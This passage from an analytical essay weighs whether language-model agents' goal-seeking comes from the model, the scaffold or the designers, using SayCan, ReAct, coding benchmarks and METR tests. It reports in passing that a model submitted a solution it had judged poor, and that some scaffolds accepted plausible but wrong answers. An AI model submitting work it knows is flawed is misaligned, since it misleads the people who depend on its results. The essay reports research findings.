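| SayCan, using existing skills | Demonstrations, ratings, the simulator and the prompt | Usually nothing |
| SayCan, with a new skill | The same | A policy or script, an affordance and examples in the prompt |
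| Voyager in Minecraft | Control functions, prompts and the overall goal | Usually nothing |
| LangChain's first general agent | The prompt, the loop and the parser | A function and a short description for each new tool |

Prompting greatly reduced the work in the last column, but much of the work in the middle column remained. SayCan could respond to a spilled drink without a demonstration of that task because people had already spent months teaching the robot to pick things up. If the task had required wringing out a cloth, somebody would have had to build that skill first. Voyager could easily add skills within Minecraft, but moving it to another game would require new control functions.

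Some of the one-time work is also shared among many users. Every programmer who ran LangChain's agent on one of OpenAI's instruction-tuned models benefited from the work of OpenAI's contractors without repeating it.

People sometimes have to help with individual attempts too. In one ALFWorld game that ReAct was failing, a person deleted a false sentence from one thought and added hints to another, and the system then succeeded. This took much less typing than playing the game, but the person had to follow the attempt closely enough to notice the mistake.

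Choosing the right exemplars is another recurring job, though it is easy in ALFWorld because the type of each game is known in advance. Verma and colleagues avoided the choice by putting exemplars for all six types of game in one prompt, which worked about as well as ordinary ReAct for the three models that could take a prompt that long. They still used the game's type to put the matching exemplar last, where it had worked best with GPT-3.5 Turbo. An ordinary user's request has no such label, so a person or another program would have to work out which exemplar fits.

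## The argument that agency is cheap once prediction is strong

ReAct replaced thousands of demonstrations with a handful of worked examples. One explanation is that the language model had already learned most of what an agent needs by predicting text. The argument runs as follows:

1. People pursuing goals wrote most human text, so predicting it well requires some model of goals and plans.
2. A prompt can make a language model continue the text as a person with a particular goal would.
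3. A short program can turn that continuation into actions and add their results to the text.
4. The resulting system adjusts its actions towards the goal.

If all of this is true, anyone who has a strong predictor can make an agent for little extra.

### What "cheap" measures

The argument covers only the resources needed to turn a predictor into an agent, not pretraining, which is enormously expensive. Even those resources can be small by one measure and large by another.

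A simple agent takes little code. In *You Should Write An Agent*, the programmer Thomas Ptacek writes a chatbot in 15 lines of Python, then turns it into an agent of about 50 lines with one tool, ping, which checks whether another computer responds. When Ptacek asked about the connection to Google, the model pinged three Google addresses, although the code contained no instruction to try more than one. Willison (2025), in *You should write an agent*, called this kind of loop the new "hello world" of AI engineering, after the first program that beginners traditionally write.

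Those 50 lines relied on GPT-5, which OpenAI had already trained to call tools. Ptacek thinks a programmer could rebuild Claude Code, a coding agent, but not the model behind it.

The argument is weaker when computing power is counted. The model keeps no memory between calls, so the program sends it the whole record again at every step. If each step adds 1,000 tokens, the model processes 1,000 + 2,000 + … + 20,000 = 210,000 tokens in a 20-step attempt, although the finished record contains only 20,000. Storing intermediate results avoids much of the repeated work, but a long task still takes far more computation than a single answer.

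The time people need to build an agent depends on how well it has to work. In *Build an Autonomous Agent Using This Simple Recipe!*, the computer scientist Andrew Ng writes that a few lines of code now produce a "highly autonomous, moderately capable, and highly unreliable agent". According to Ng, hardly any commercially valuable agents were built so simply, and most needed much more code to guide them step by step. He expected this to change as models improved.

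### Language models as models of agents

*Language Models as Agent Models* (Andreas, December 2022) gives the best statement of the first two premises. The first is that a language model, while predicting text, sometimes infers a rough and partial representation of the beliefs, desires and intentions of the text's author or of people the text describes. The second is that this representation influences what the model writes, much as a person's intentions influence what they say.

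In Andreas's account, an author has beliefs and desires, forms an intention and then writes something. The model sees only the writing. But if z stands for everything relevant about the author, the ideal prediction is an average over possible authors:

p(next | text) = Σ p(next | z, text) × p(z | text).

A model that can work out who is probably writing will therefore predict better.

Andreas tested this on an artificial encyclopedia. A third of its authors believe a set of statements A, a third believe a different set B, and the rest are credulous and believe both sets, even where they contradict each other. Each article has one author, who lists ten statements they believe.

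Suppose that A and B are the same size and do not overlap. If an article opens with a statement from A, the probability that its author believes only A is 2/3, because a credulous author would have drawn from A only half the time. After five statements from A in a row, the probability is 32/33, or about 97%.

Andreas trained a small network on 10,000 such articles without author labels. A simple classifier could then identify the type of author with 98% accuracy from the network's internal activity at the fifth token. If each statement is one token, this is about the highest accuracy possible under the assumptions above, since a credulous author occasionally draws five statements in a row from the same set. When Andreas set the network's starting activity to the average for articles by believers in A, it produced A-type text 89% of the time.

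The network as a whole had no consistent beliefs because its articles contradicted one another, but Andreas could make it write like an author with consistent beliefs.

For evidence from more realistic models, Andreas draws on other researchers' experiments:

- Radford and colleagues trained a network on 82 million Amazon reviews. The activity of a single neuron predicted whether a film review was positive with 92% accuracy, although the network had never seen a rating. Fixing the neuron at a high or low value controlled whether the network wrote praise or complaints.
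- Li and colleagues could read the states of objects from a model's internal activity with up to 97% accuracy. When they edited the representation of a beaker to make it empty, the model never wrote an instruction to pour it out.
- Lin and colleagues asked questions to which the most common answer on the internet is wrong. A prompt that attributed the answers to a careful "Professor Smith" raised the share of truthful answers from about 38% to 58%. A prompt full of conspiracy theories lowered it to less than 20%.

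The neuron and beaker experiments are the stronger evidence, because changing something inside the network changed what it wrote as expected. The Professor Smith experiment is the only one about a goal, and it changed only the prompt. It shows that describing a truthful author makes the answers more truthful, but not that the network represents truthfulness as a goal. None of these experiments involved pursuing a goal over many steps, and Andreas says they reveal only "narrow slices" of beliefs, desires and intentions.

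*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) restates the idea with a more capable model. The base version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed a story in which Linda asks David for a reference without knowing that he wants the same job, and David gives her a lukewarm one. Writing this requires tracking what each character wants and knows. The paper calls the ability to simulate such characters a kind of "meta-agency", because a developer can reuse it for many different goals and beliefs.

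### Modelling a goal and pursuing it

Modelling a goal is different from pursuing it, but the argument does not depend on the model wanting anything. A historian may predict a general's next order without wanting either side to win. If somebody sent the historian's predictions to the army as orders, the troops would move much as they would have under the general. A wrapper similarly turns a language model's text into actions.

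People can easily mean different things by "agency", as two participants in a 2023 online debate did. The first said that language models had surprisingly little agency for their apparent intelligence, and that people who expected tools to become agents had not predicted this gap. The second replied that the models "show an enormous amount of agency", pointing out that they wrote plans without being asked and that people had tried to make GPT-3 autonomous within weeks of getting access to it in June 2020. The first answered that models use tools if someone provides them, but that they react and then go silent, with no discernible drive to change the world.

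The point about silence is right for a model on its own, but not for one in a loop. The goal still comes from the prompt, which is all the four premises require, because the argument is about how easily someone can build a system that pursues an assigned goal. The reply overstated the case by saying that models could control robots "without any training whatsoever", which ignores the training behind robot skills like those SayCan uses.

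### Characters that are shallow or drift

One objection to the second premise is that the character in the text may not be consistent enough to rely on. Andreas gives an example from text-davinci-002 of two sentences that are each plausible but that no coherent person would write together. The narrator says that they never ate grilled cheese before their mother died, then adds that she always made it for them when they were a child.

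Characters can also change as the text grows. A language model's predictions are not tied to one author at the start, and every new token is further evidence about who is writing. If an agent's record includes a careless action, a careless author becomes more probable, and so does another careless action.

Further training does not entirely prevent such problems. Marks and colleagues describe a Claude model that, while running a vending machine business, told a customer it would deliver products in person, wearing a navy blue blazer and a red tie. They suggest that the model was drawing on the human characters in its training text. Anthropic's *assistant axis* page says that even the people who shape the company's assistant character do not fully know who it is.

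These failures limit which tasks an agent can do, but they do not make the second premise false. An agent looking for a train ticket needs a destination, a budget and a sensible way to search, not a whole personality. The wrapper can also repeat the goal at every step, so the model does not have to infer it from a long record. A character that must stay consistent for weeks without anyone checking it is much harder to get from a prompt.

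### Connecting text to the world

Many researchers thought that connecting words to perception and movement was the hard part of building an agent, and that a text predictor would not help much. Andreas partly agrees. The models of 2022 could not form new long-term memories, and they lacked the means for robust planning or for continuous perception and control. Planning programs can search for as long as a problem requires, whereas a language model does a fixed amount of computation for each token. Writing out intermediate steps gives it more computation but uses up context.

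How hard it is to turn a model into an agent depends on where the agent acts. A few lines of code can connect a model to files, web pages and computer commands, because these already consist of text. Physical tasks such as cracking an egg require much more, and even the best robot systems of 2026 did badly on RobotAgentBench at open-ended household jobs.

Andreas also argues that pretraining on text reduces the physical training a machine needs. People spend years interacting with a child who is learning to speak, and repeating this with a machine would be impractically slow. A model that already relates goals to words might need far less interaction. This claim is more modest than the third premise because the model would still need some further training.

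### Errors over many steps

An agent can get most steps of a task right and still usually fail. Suppose a task takes 20 steps, the agent gets each step right 95% of the time, and a single error ruins the result. If errors are independent, the chance of success is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%.

| Reliability of each step | 5 steps | 20 steps | 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 77% | 36% | 0.6% |
| 99% | 95% | 82% | 37% |
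| 99.5% | 98% | 90% | 61% |

A small improvement in the model can therefore greatly improve the agent. Raising the reliability of each step from 95% to 99.5% would look minor on a test of single steps, but would turn an agent that usually fails at 20-step tasks into one that usually succeeds.

The calculation is too pessimistic about agents that can notice and repair their errors. If an agent repairs a fraction r of them, its chance of success over 20 steps becomes

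(1 − 0.05 × (1 − r))²⁰.

Repairing half the errors would raise it from 36% to 60%.

Qin, Huang and colleagues (2026) measured something close to r in *Evaluating Agentic Capabilities Before Post-Training*. They had models fix bugs in real software and recorded how often a model made a valid new edit after its code failed a test. The base version of Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, an open model, did so 32% of the time, and the version with further training did so 64% of the time. Under the generous assumption that every such edit repaired an error, these rates would give success rates of 50% and 69% in the 20-step example.

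The calculation can also be too optimistic because errors tend to cluster, as in ReAct's repetitive loops. Some errors, such as deleting the only copy of a file, cannot be repaired.

### Base models as agents

Some sceptics argued that if language models learned agency from text, base models should have shown it by the time of GPT-4, and that they had not. But scaffolds made for chat models rely on instructions and fixed formats, and base models do badly in them. A low score may only mean that the model did not identify what kind of text it was supposed to continue.

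Qin and colleagues adapted the scaffolds instead of training the models. They formatted each attempt as a log, with thoughts in plain text and commands and results between markers. They began the log with the first three steps an instruction-tuned model had taken on the same task. These steps could point to relevant files, but the researchers checked that they did not reveal the solution. If the base model repeated itself or tried to finish without editing anything, it got one hint.

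On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 bug reports from real software projects, the six base models fixed between 4% and 39% of the bugs in a single attempt, depending on the model and scaffold. With eight attempts at each bug, the best model fixed 62% at least once.

On a sample of 100 bugs, the Qwen model fixed 4% when the log was in JSON, a strict data format, and 33% when it was in the format that Qin and colleagues chose. A wrapper with an unsuitable log format could therefore have hidden most of what this model could do.

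Qin and colleagues also compared two of the base models with versions that their developers had trained further.

| | Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, base | Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, trained further | MiMo-V2.5, base | MiMo-V2.5, trained further |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed the bug in one attempt | 34% | 49% | 38% | 74% |
| Tested its code | 86% | 97% | 77% | 100% |
| Made a valid new edit after a failed test | 32% | 64% | 28% | 57% |
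| Explicitly submitted its work | 21% | 52% | 27% | 89% |
| Produced no change to the code | 23% | 13% | 35% | 2% |

The base models often explored, edited and tested code, so they already had much of the routine. They were much worse at revising their work after a failure and at finishing. The comparison is rough because the two versions of each model used different scaffolds, and only the base models got the three opening steps and the hints.

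These results support the argument, but perhaps less than they seem to, because a base model in 2026 may have learned from more than ordinary human writing. Qin and colleagues tracked one of their own models through pretraining. Its success rate rose from 10% before they added text resembling records of agents at work to 27% at the end of the stage in which they added it. They began training on longer texts at the same time, so the new data may not explain the whole increase.

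The 10% result comes closest here to testing the original argument. But even that model had trained on questions and answers and examples of instruction following, and it had help from the opening steps. Some of the real fixes may also have been in its training data, since the projects are public. Training a model to predict mostly ordinary text seems to have produced an agent that could occasionally fix a real bug, which is impressive but not very useful.

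The first premise was about text that people had written anyway, but somebody first has to produce the records of other agents. That difference remains even if one says that prediction explains the 27% too, on the grounds that predicting those records is still prediction.

### Whether reinforcement learning adds ability

If reinforcement learning only makes a model use its existing abilities more often, most of an agent's ability comes from pretraining. If it adds new abilities, strong prediction may not be enough.

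Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) tried to distinguish these possibilities in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* by giving models many attempts at each problem. They measured pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. Even a model with a 2% chance of solving a problem on each attempt has about a 92% chance (1 − 0.98¹²⁸) of solving it at least once in 128 independent attempts.

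An invented example with two problems shows how training can improve one result and worsen the other.

| | Problem 1, one attempt | Problem 2, one attempt | Average, one attempt | Average, 128 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 50% | 2% | 26% | 96% |
| After training | 90% | 0% | 45% | 50% |

Yue and colleagues found this pattern in mathematics, programming and problems with images. The trained models did better with one attempt, but their base models overtook them with tens or hundreds of attempts. On one mathematics test, a base model with 32 billion weights led its trained version by about nine points at 128 attempts. The base models were also fairly likely to write the trained models' solutions.

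Lucky guesses do not seem to explain the result. Yue and colleagues took the hardest questions that a base model could solve on a school mathematics test and read the reasoning behind its correct answers. For 24 of the 25 questions, at least one correct answer came from sound reasoning.

*APTBench* (2025), a test of base models' potential as agents, cites Yue and colleagues for the view that pretraining establishes a model's core capabilities. That stretches their findings, because they did not test agents, and they suggest that reinforcement learning might add more if models could interact with an environment over many turns. Their comparisons on programming and image problems also started from models that had already been fine-tuned, not from base models. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) disputes the limit even for reasoning, arguing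 that a suitable curriculum can take a model beyond it.

Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, repeated the test with a search tool. Their hardest tasks were 100 questions in which the second search depends on the result of the first, for example finding a film's director and then looking up the director's nationality. With 64 attempts at each question, the original model solved 77 at least once and the version trained by reinforcement learning solved 81. With one attempt, the trained version did slightly worse (34% against 36%).

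Zhai and colleagues conclude that training let the agent solve questions that the original model could not solve in any number of attempts. Their data are too limited to support this. The trained model gained five questions and lost one, and a split at least that uneven would occur about 22% of the time if gains and losses were equally likely. A model that answers a question correctly 1% of the time would also fail all of 64 attempts about half the time. The 7-billion-weight model they call the base had already been instruction-tuned, so the experiment provides little evidence about the step from pure prediction to agency.

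The comparison with imitation is more convincing. When Zhai and colleagues trained the same model to copy expert solutions to the same 200 practice questions, it solved only 73 of the test questions. It missed nine that the model trained with reinforcement learning solved, and solved only one that the other model missed. It also tried a much narrower range of searches. Zhai and colleagues think that reinforcement learning mostly made the model's existing strategies more or less frequent, according to how often they led to correct answers. Even if the four extra questions are a real gain, the strategies behind it probably came from earlier training.

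Reinforcement learning can create abilities in other settings. Marks and colleagues point out that networks with random starting weights learned to play Go at a superhuman level with no human games to copy. The evidence they cite for language models is mixed. Guo and colleagues found that models struggled to learn encryption schemes that were uncommon in their pretraining data, while Donoway and colleagues found that small models seemed to learn to solve hard chess puzzles from scratch. Whether training adds ability probably depends on how much of it there is and how far the task is from anything in the pretraining text.

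### Why developers train agents to act

The leading agents of 2026 have had extensive training in how to act, so their successes are poor evidence that prediction and a wrapper are enough. A 50-line program that works well with such a model mainly shows that the model's developer had already trained it to act. But the training does not show that prediction contributed little. Developers would have good reason to pay for that training even if it only made existing abilities more reliable, because an agent that fixes 74% of bugs is worth far more than one that fixes 38%.

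The gains from pretraining and later training also seem to add together. *Scaling Agents via Continual Pre-training* (2025) describes a base model given extra pretraining on agent behaviour. After fine-tuning, this model consistently did better than the ordinary base model fine-tuned on the same data, but its results still varied a lot with the choice of fine-tuning data.

Repeated attempts can replace some of this training. The base version of MiMo-V2.5 fixed 38% of bugs with one attempt and 59% with eight, while the trained version fixed 74% with one. Repeated attempts also require a way to recognise a successful one. A software project may have tests that do this, but an agent that has to send an email or make a payment often gets only one attempt.

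## Did the model, the scaffold or the designers supply the agency?

People who doubt that strong prediction makes agency easy to build usually attribute the goal-seeking either to the scaffold, meaning the loop around the model, or to the designers, who chose the goal, the actions, the examples and the stopping rule. Researchers can test both explanations by changing the model, the scaffold or the task while keeping the other two fixed. In the systems tested this way, the model chose most of the steps and people supplied the goals. The scaffold's contribution ranged from almost nothing to more than half of the score.

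### Two ways to deny the model the credit

A scaffold can prompt a language model to make a plan, criticise the plan, carry it out, review the result and start again. In a 2023 forum discussion, one participant predicted that scaffolds like this would elicit most real-world "agency", and that it would not come from the language model itself. Such a system does persist largely because its code keeps calling the model.

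The same participant was 85% confident that if AI could write novels as good as those in a typical bookshop by December 2025, systems about as tool-like as GPT-4 could do it. Others objected that nobody knew how to measure "tool-like", so nobody could settle the bet.

The designer reply is that the agency ultimately comes from the people who wrote the loop, and the system indirectly carries out their intentions. Another participant compared such systems to a short-sighted employee who does the work while a manager with a long-term aim keeps giving new directions.

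Sometimes a language model writes the scaffold, as Claude did for many of the robot tools that Ge and colleagues tested. This doesn't affect the scaffold reply, but anyone defending the designer reply then has to say that the agency came from whoever asked for the tools, who may know very little about how they work.

### Changing one part at a time

Weak models in good loops often fail to pursue a goal even clumsily, which suggests that the loop doesn't supply the goal-seeking. ReAct's loop made the smaller PaLM models worse at answering questions. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* describes a purer test, in which researchers gave each model the plan and all the knowledge that a long task required. The models only had to carry out the steps, and larger ones did so correctly for far more turns.

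Someone who thinks the scaffold supplies the agency can reply that this shows only that the model is necessary, and the scaffold is necessary too. A weak model may also fail for a mundane reason, such as writing commands that the parser rejects.

Both points are fair, but the model and the scaffold can both be necessary and still contribute different things. A loop around a random text generator keeps it running but gives it no direction. A scaffold that prompts the model to criticise a plan adds some direction, but the model still has to be able to recognise a bad plan.

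The reverse test keeps the model and cuts the scaffold down to a minimum. Removing the whole scaffold is uninformative, because the model alone can only write text. Researchers have done this test most thoroughly with coding agents.

Changing the task is a better test of the designer reply. If a system's success comes mostly from its designers' preparation, it should fail on tasks they did not prepare for. The results are mixed. ReAct's performance collapsed when its prompt examples came from the wrong type of household game, which supports the designer reply. But Ahn and colleagues also gave SayCan three requests in each of four languages, although all its prompt examples were in English. It planned 11 of the 12 correctly, failing only on a French request for help with a spilled drink. The robot's designers had not prepared it for French, Spanish or Chinese, which PaLM had learned from its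 training text.

### Dividing the credit for SayCan's plans

SayCan multiplied a score from the language model by a score from the affordance functions, so dividing the credit between them looks easy. Ahn and colleagues measured how often SayCan planned correctly with both parts and with the language model alone. They did not test the affordance functions alone, but one can roughly predict the result. The program would pick whichever skill was most likely to succeed, regardless of the request. Because "put down" always scored 1.0 and "done" only 0.1, it would rarely take a useful step and almost never finish. The table assumes that it would get no plans right.

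| Parts in use | Correct plans, all 101 instructions | Correct plans, 11 instructions with varied starting situations |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0% | 0% |
| Affordances only (assumed) | 0% | 0% |
| Language model only | 67% | 18% |
| Both | 84% | 64% |

Suppose each part gets credit for the improvement from adding it. Across all 101 instructions, if the language model is added first, it gets 67 points and the affordances get 17. If the affordances are added first, they get nothing and the language model gets all 84.

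The order matters even more for the 11 instructions in the last column. The language model accounts for 18 of the 64 points if it comes first and all 64 if it comes second. Two people who agree on every measurement could therefore disagree about whether the affordances supplied most of the ability or the language model supplied all of it.

A standard compromise, the Shapley value, averages each part's credit over every order in which the parts could be added. It gives the language model 75.5 points and the affordances 8.5 for the full set, and 41 and 23 for the smaller one. This treats the parts evenly, but it only divides the credit and adds no information about how the robot worked.

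SayCan's scores with parts removed are not all directly comparable. The two versions without a language model scored 0% and 9% on execution, while the version without affordances scored 67% on planning. The full robot planned 84% of the instructions correctly and executed 74%. If the version without affordances had carried out its plans equally well, it would have completed about 67 × 74/84 = 59% of the instructions. That is still far above 9%, but the two versions without a language model did not use the affordances either, so they don't show the effect of removing the language model alone.

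In the drawer tests, for example, planning succeeded 100% of the time and execution 33%, so whether the robot's skills look irrelevant or like the main obstacle depends on which one measures.

The effect of removing a part also depends on what replaces it. When Ahn and colleagues replaced PaLM with FLAN, planning success fell by 14 points, slightly less than the 17 points it fell when they removed the affordances. This does not mean the affordances were more important than the language model, because FLAN was itself a capable model.

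Larger experiments have the same problem. Suppose that a scaffold without a model scores 0, a model without a scaffold scores 0, and the two together score 80. The usual statistical method divides the variation among these scores into an effect of the model, an effect of the scaffold, and an interaction that depends on the combination. Here, each accounts for exactly one third of the variation.

*MedicalHarness* (2026), a comparison of models and scaffolds on medical tasks, defines the scaffold's share as

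(SS_H + SS_MH) / SS_T,

where SS_H is the variation due to the scaffold (which recent papers often call a harness), SS_MH is the interaction and SS_T is the total. By this formula the loop in the example gets two thirds of the credit. A share for the model, defined in the same way, would also be two thirds. The paper reports the interaction separately as well, which lets readers see how much of the scaffold's share depends on this convention.

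### What designers choose

People also act through tools, instructions and institutions that others built. A nurse follows a hospital's procedures, uses its equipment and works towards targets its managers set, but it is still the nurse who gives the injections. So relying on other people's goals and tools does not by itself rule out agency.

A defender of the designer reply can point out that the nurse can refuse an order or resign, and has plans outside work. A wrapper has no comparable life outside its task, and if somebody deletes the goal from its prompt, nothing else in the system restores it. The comparison with the nurse shows that borrowed tools do not rule out agency, but not that a wrapper has goals of its own.

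Another objection is that designers often cannot foresee the steps a system will take. Ptacek's 50-line program pinged three Google addresses although nobody had told it to try more than one, so it would be odd to say that Ptacek chose to ping the third.

People can be responsible for things they did not foresee. The programmers of a chess computer cannot predict its moves, yet they deserve credit when it wins, because they built it to search for winning moves. The same probably holds for blame. But one party can be responsible for an outcome while another selects the steps towards it. Somebody who starts a rumour, for example, may be responsible for how far it spreads without having chosen who repeats it.

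The designer reply therefore accounts well for the goal, the permitted actions and much of the responsibility, but poorly for the individual steps, unless the designers fixed those too, as some do. *Harness Leverage Across Model Size* (2026) describes Agentless, a 2024 coding system whose deliberately narrow scaffold could outperform systems that gave the model more freedom. Programmers sometimes judged what to do next better than the models of that time did.

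### Minimal coding agents

By 2025, a language model needed much less help to fix software bugs. To compare models without also comparing scaffolds, the team behind SWE-bench built mini-SWE-agent, a ReAct loop of about 100 lines in which the model's only tool is a command line. According to *mini-swe-agent 2.3.0*, the program runs each command independently, without keeping a session open. The model receives the record of the attempt, unchanged, as its prompt.

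With Claude Sonnet 4, this small program fixed 65% of the bugs in SWE-bench Verified. Anthropic had reported about 70% with its own scaffold.

*Beyond the Model* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used the public leaderboard to measure the gains from larger scaffolds. The table gives these gains, in percentage points, over mini-SWE-agent with the same model.

| | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Claude 4 Sonnet | Claude 4 Opus |
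|---|---|---|---|
| mini-SWE-agent | 52.8% | 64.9% | 67.6% |
| Gain with SWE-agent | 9.6 | 4.1 | Not reported |
| Gain with OpenHands | 13.6 | 5.5 | Not reported |
| Gain with a scaffold listed as "Tools" | 10.4 | 7.5 | 5.6 |

The gains from scaffolds shrank as the models improved. This could be partly because a better model leaves fewer bugs for a scaffold to help with. That does not explain the whole decline, because the share of mini-SWE-agent's failures that OpenHands eliminated also fell, from 29% with Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 16% with Claude 4 Sonnet. For "Tools", the share barely changed, from 22% to 21%.

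*From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), a survey, found the same trend over a longer period. Scores with Claude 3.5 Sonnet ranged from 33.6% to 53.6% depending on the scaffold. Scores with Claude Opus 4 and 4.5 ranged from 73.2% to 77.6%, and part of that smaller spread reflects the difference between the two models.

Leaderboard entries come from different teams, so Hu and colleagues also ran a controlled comparison on 300 harder bugs. They tested five Qwen models and five DeepSeek models, each with mini-SWE-agent and with OpenCode, a much more elaborate coding product. OpenCode's lead fell from 6 percentage points with the weakest Qwen model (about 18 more bugs fixed) to 2.7 with the strongest (about 8 more), though this drop could partly be chance.

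The DeepSeek results were less regular. OpenCode hardly helped the weakest model and helped the middle ones more. The strongest model scored 34.3% with OpenCode and 33.7% without it. Hu and colleagues suggest that a model can be too weak to use a complex scaffold, or strong enough not to need one.

### Simple loops against commercial products

METR, an organisation that tests what AI systems can do, measures a model's "time horizon", which is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model completes about half the time. METR mostly uses two general scaffolds of its own. One is a plain ReAct loop. In the other, Triframe, copies of the model suggest a strategy, propose several actions and rate them, and then the program carries out the highest-rated action.

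A forum post, *You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR*, objected that much of the recent progress in real work had come from Claude Code and Codex, the coding products of Anthropic and OpenAI, so tests in METR's own scaffolds would miss it. A reply pointed out that METR had tested both products.

METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) found no significant advantage for Claude Code over a ReAct loop or for Codex over Triframe. The analysis repeatedly resampled the results to measure how often one scaffold beat the other. With Claude Opus 4.5, Claude Code won in 50.7% of the samples. With GPT-5, Codex won in only 14.5%. Giving Claude Code four times as many tokens barely changed its result.

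The products sometimes led the models to behave in ways that did not suit the test. At the end of many runs in Codex, GPT-5 offered further help, although there was no user. In one run in Claude Code, Opus made a four-step plan, identified its solution as poor at the last step, and submitted it anyway.

This is good evidence that a strong model doesn't need an elaborate scaffold to be an agent. It is weaker evidence about how useful Claude Code and Codex are, because people normally check in on them during a task, and METR's tasks allowed no human help. METR's wrappers for the two products were also still a little rough.

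### Where the scaffold still matters

The larger scaffolds helped again when Hu and colleagues switched to ProgramBench, where an agent has to recreate an entire program from a working copy that it can run but not read. OpenCode raised the strongest Qwen model's score from 42.9 to 51.7 and the strongest DeepSeek model's from 45.1 to 52.5. On bug repair, it had added 2.7 and 0.6 points to the same models' scores. Only the newest models benefited consistently on ProgramBench, so the scaffold did not compensate for a weak model on this task.

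Hu and colleagues then added one component at a time to mini-SWE-agent. The most useful component was a set of subagents, which are separate calls to the model with their own instructions. These studied the original program, compared its output with the new program's and reviewed the result, and they raised the two models' scores by 5.9 and 4.5 points. Subagents for general software work, such as design and testing, lowered both scores. Summarising old parts of the record also lowered them, by 4.9 and 3.9 points, probably because it discarded details that the model needed later.

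These results support the designer reply more than the scaffold reply. The helpful subagents reflected someone's understanding of this particular task, and delegating without that understanding did harm.

Attempts to recreate two programs show the difference a fuller scaffold could make. With jq, a program for processing data, the agent in mini-SWE-agent ran the original 133 times and still passed only 25% of the tests. With all of Hu and colleagues' components, it ran the original 43 times and passed 68%. With a calendar program, the agent instead ran the original too few times, just 3 before writing its own version. The fuller scaffold increased this to 45 and raised the pass rate from 62% to 75%.

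In *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, Starace (2026) tested a scaffold close to the loop from the 2023 prediction. The scaffold uses separate model calls to plan, to act, and to rate progress and request revisions. Starace compared it with ReAct and with a scaffold that plans once and then executes. Five models made three attempts at each of 139 questions, which required research, reading files and several steps of reasoning.

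On the harder questions, the plan-act-rate loop beat ReAct with the three Claude models but not with Gemini 3.1 Pro or GPT-5.5. If the loop supplied most of the agency, its benefits should have transferred more easily from one company's models to another's.

Starace had also predicted that the most capable models would depend least on the scaffold, and the results contradicted this. The largest gap between the best and worst scaffold, 28 points, was for Claude Opus 4.7 on the harder questions. That figure excludes attempts affected by a software fault, and counting them as failures halves it to 14 points. ReAct also had a different web tool from the other two scaffolds, which may explain some of the gap. The result is still a good reason not to assume that scaffolds matter less with every new model.

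Badly matched scaffolds can do far more damage. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) cites a bug-fixing test on which Claude Sonnet 4.5 fell from 68% to 34%, and GPT-5 from 46% to 12%, when a generalist scaffold replaced SWE-agent. Claude led GPT-5 by 22 points with both scaffolds. On a customer service test in *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026), a ReAct scaffold did worse than three alternatives with all three models. GPT-4o completed 10 of 15 tasks when it called tools directly and 6 when it used ReAct. The sample is tiny, but ReAct, which helped PaLM in 2022, may now hinder models trained to call tools.

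METR's finding of almost no difference is consistent with these large gaps, because METR compared scaffolds that all suited the work reasonably well. Switching between good scaffolds may change little, even though an unsuitable one can ruin the result.

Scaffolds can also differ in ways that pass rates don't measure. In *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, Vats and Golev (2026) ran two models in three scaffolds on 50 command-line tasks. For each model, pass rates differed by at most 8 percentage points between scaffolds. But one scaffold, OpenCode, used about 40 times as many tokens per solved task as another, Goose, though part of this gap may come from differences in how they count tokens.

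The scaffolds also failed in different ways. Vats and Golev classified 6 OpenHands attempts with one model and 8 with the other as accepting a plausible but wrong solution, and none from the other two scaffolds with either model. Whether a system stops when it is stuck or submits a bad answer is an important part of how it pursues a goal, and here the scaffold seems to have influenced this more than the model did.

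### Whether the scaffold's share is shrinking

The scaffold clearly contributes less than it once did to fixing ordinary software bugs. The choice of scaffold could change an older model's score by 20 points, but a recent model in a 100-line loop comes within a few points of the best. The evidence from ProgramBench and GAIA shows no such decline for harder and less familiar work.

Hu and colleagues' DeepSeek results suggest a way to reconcile these findings. A scaffold may help most on tasks a model can only just do, because the model cannot use the help on much harder tasks and does not need it on easy ones. Bug repair has become fairly routine for the strongest models, while recreating whole programs has not. If so, the scaffold contributes less to any one task as models improve, but it matters again whenever people give them harder tasks. A handful of models is not enough to confirm this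 pattern.

A single overall percentage would be misleading. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) divided up the variation in agents' scores across many benchmarks. It attributed about 33% to the difficulty of individual tasks, 26% to differences between benchmarks, about 3% to particular pairings of benchmark and scaffold, and about 1% to particular pairings of model and scaffold. The last two figures are small partly because the tasks vary so much in difficulty, and a bad scaffold could still halve a model's score on one benchmark.

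Averages over models can also hide large scaffold effects. *The Harness Is the Model* (2026) tested whether four models followed banking rules in five scaffolds. Averaged over the models, the scaffolds scored between 87% and 92%. But one Qwen model scored 82% when it had to search for the rules and 94% when a reviewer checked its work. The scaffold made no detectable difference for one DeepSeek model. *SciWorkBench* (2026) likewise found that switching from Codex to Claude Code helped some models with scientific work and hurt others.

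The designers may matter as much as before, even where the scaffold has become less important. Hu and colleagues point out that developers may have trained recent models specifically on bug repair, which would make those models less dependent on a scaffold. In Qin and colleagues' comparison, further training made models more likely to test their code, revise it after a failure and submit the result. A programmer in 2023 would have written prompts and loops to get the same behaviour. Some of that work has moved from the people who build scaffolds to the people who train models, so its effects appear as the model's contribution in a comparison of scaffolds.

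## Why the source of agency matters for safety

A behaviour is harder to inspect when developers train it into a model than when they write it into a scaffold. If a program's goal is a sentence in a file, anyone with access can read, change or delete it. Researchers can't read a goal from a model's weights this way, so they have to infer it, mostly from what the model does. It would therefore be better for safety if the agency came mainly from the scaffold.

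Because wrappers are easy to build, a developer who releases a model that only writes text also takes on the risks of releasing an agent. Any user can turn the model into one by running it in a loop with tools.

### Goals that people can read and edit

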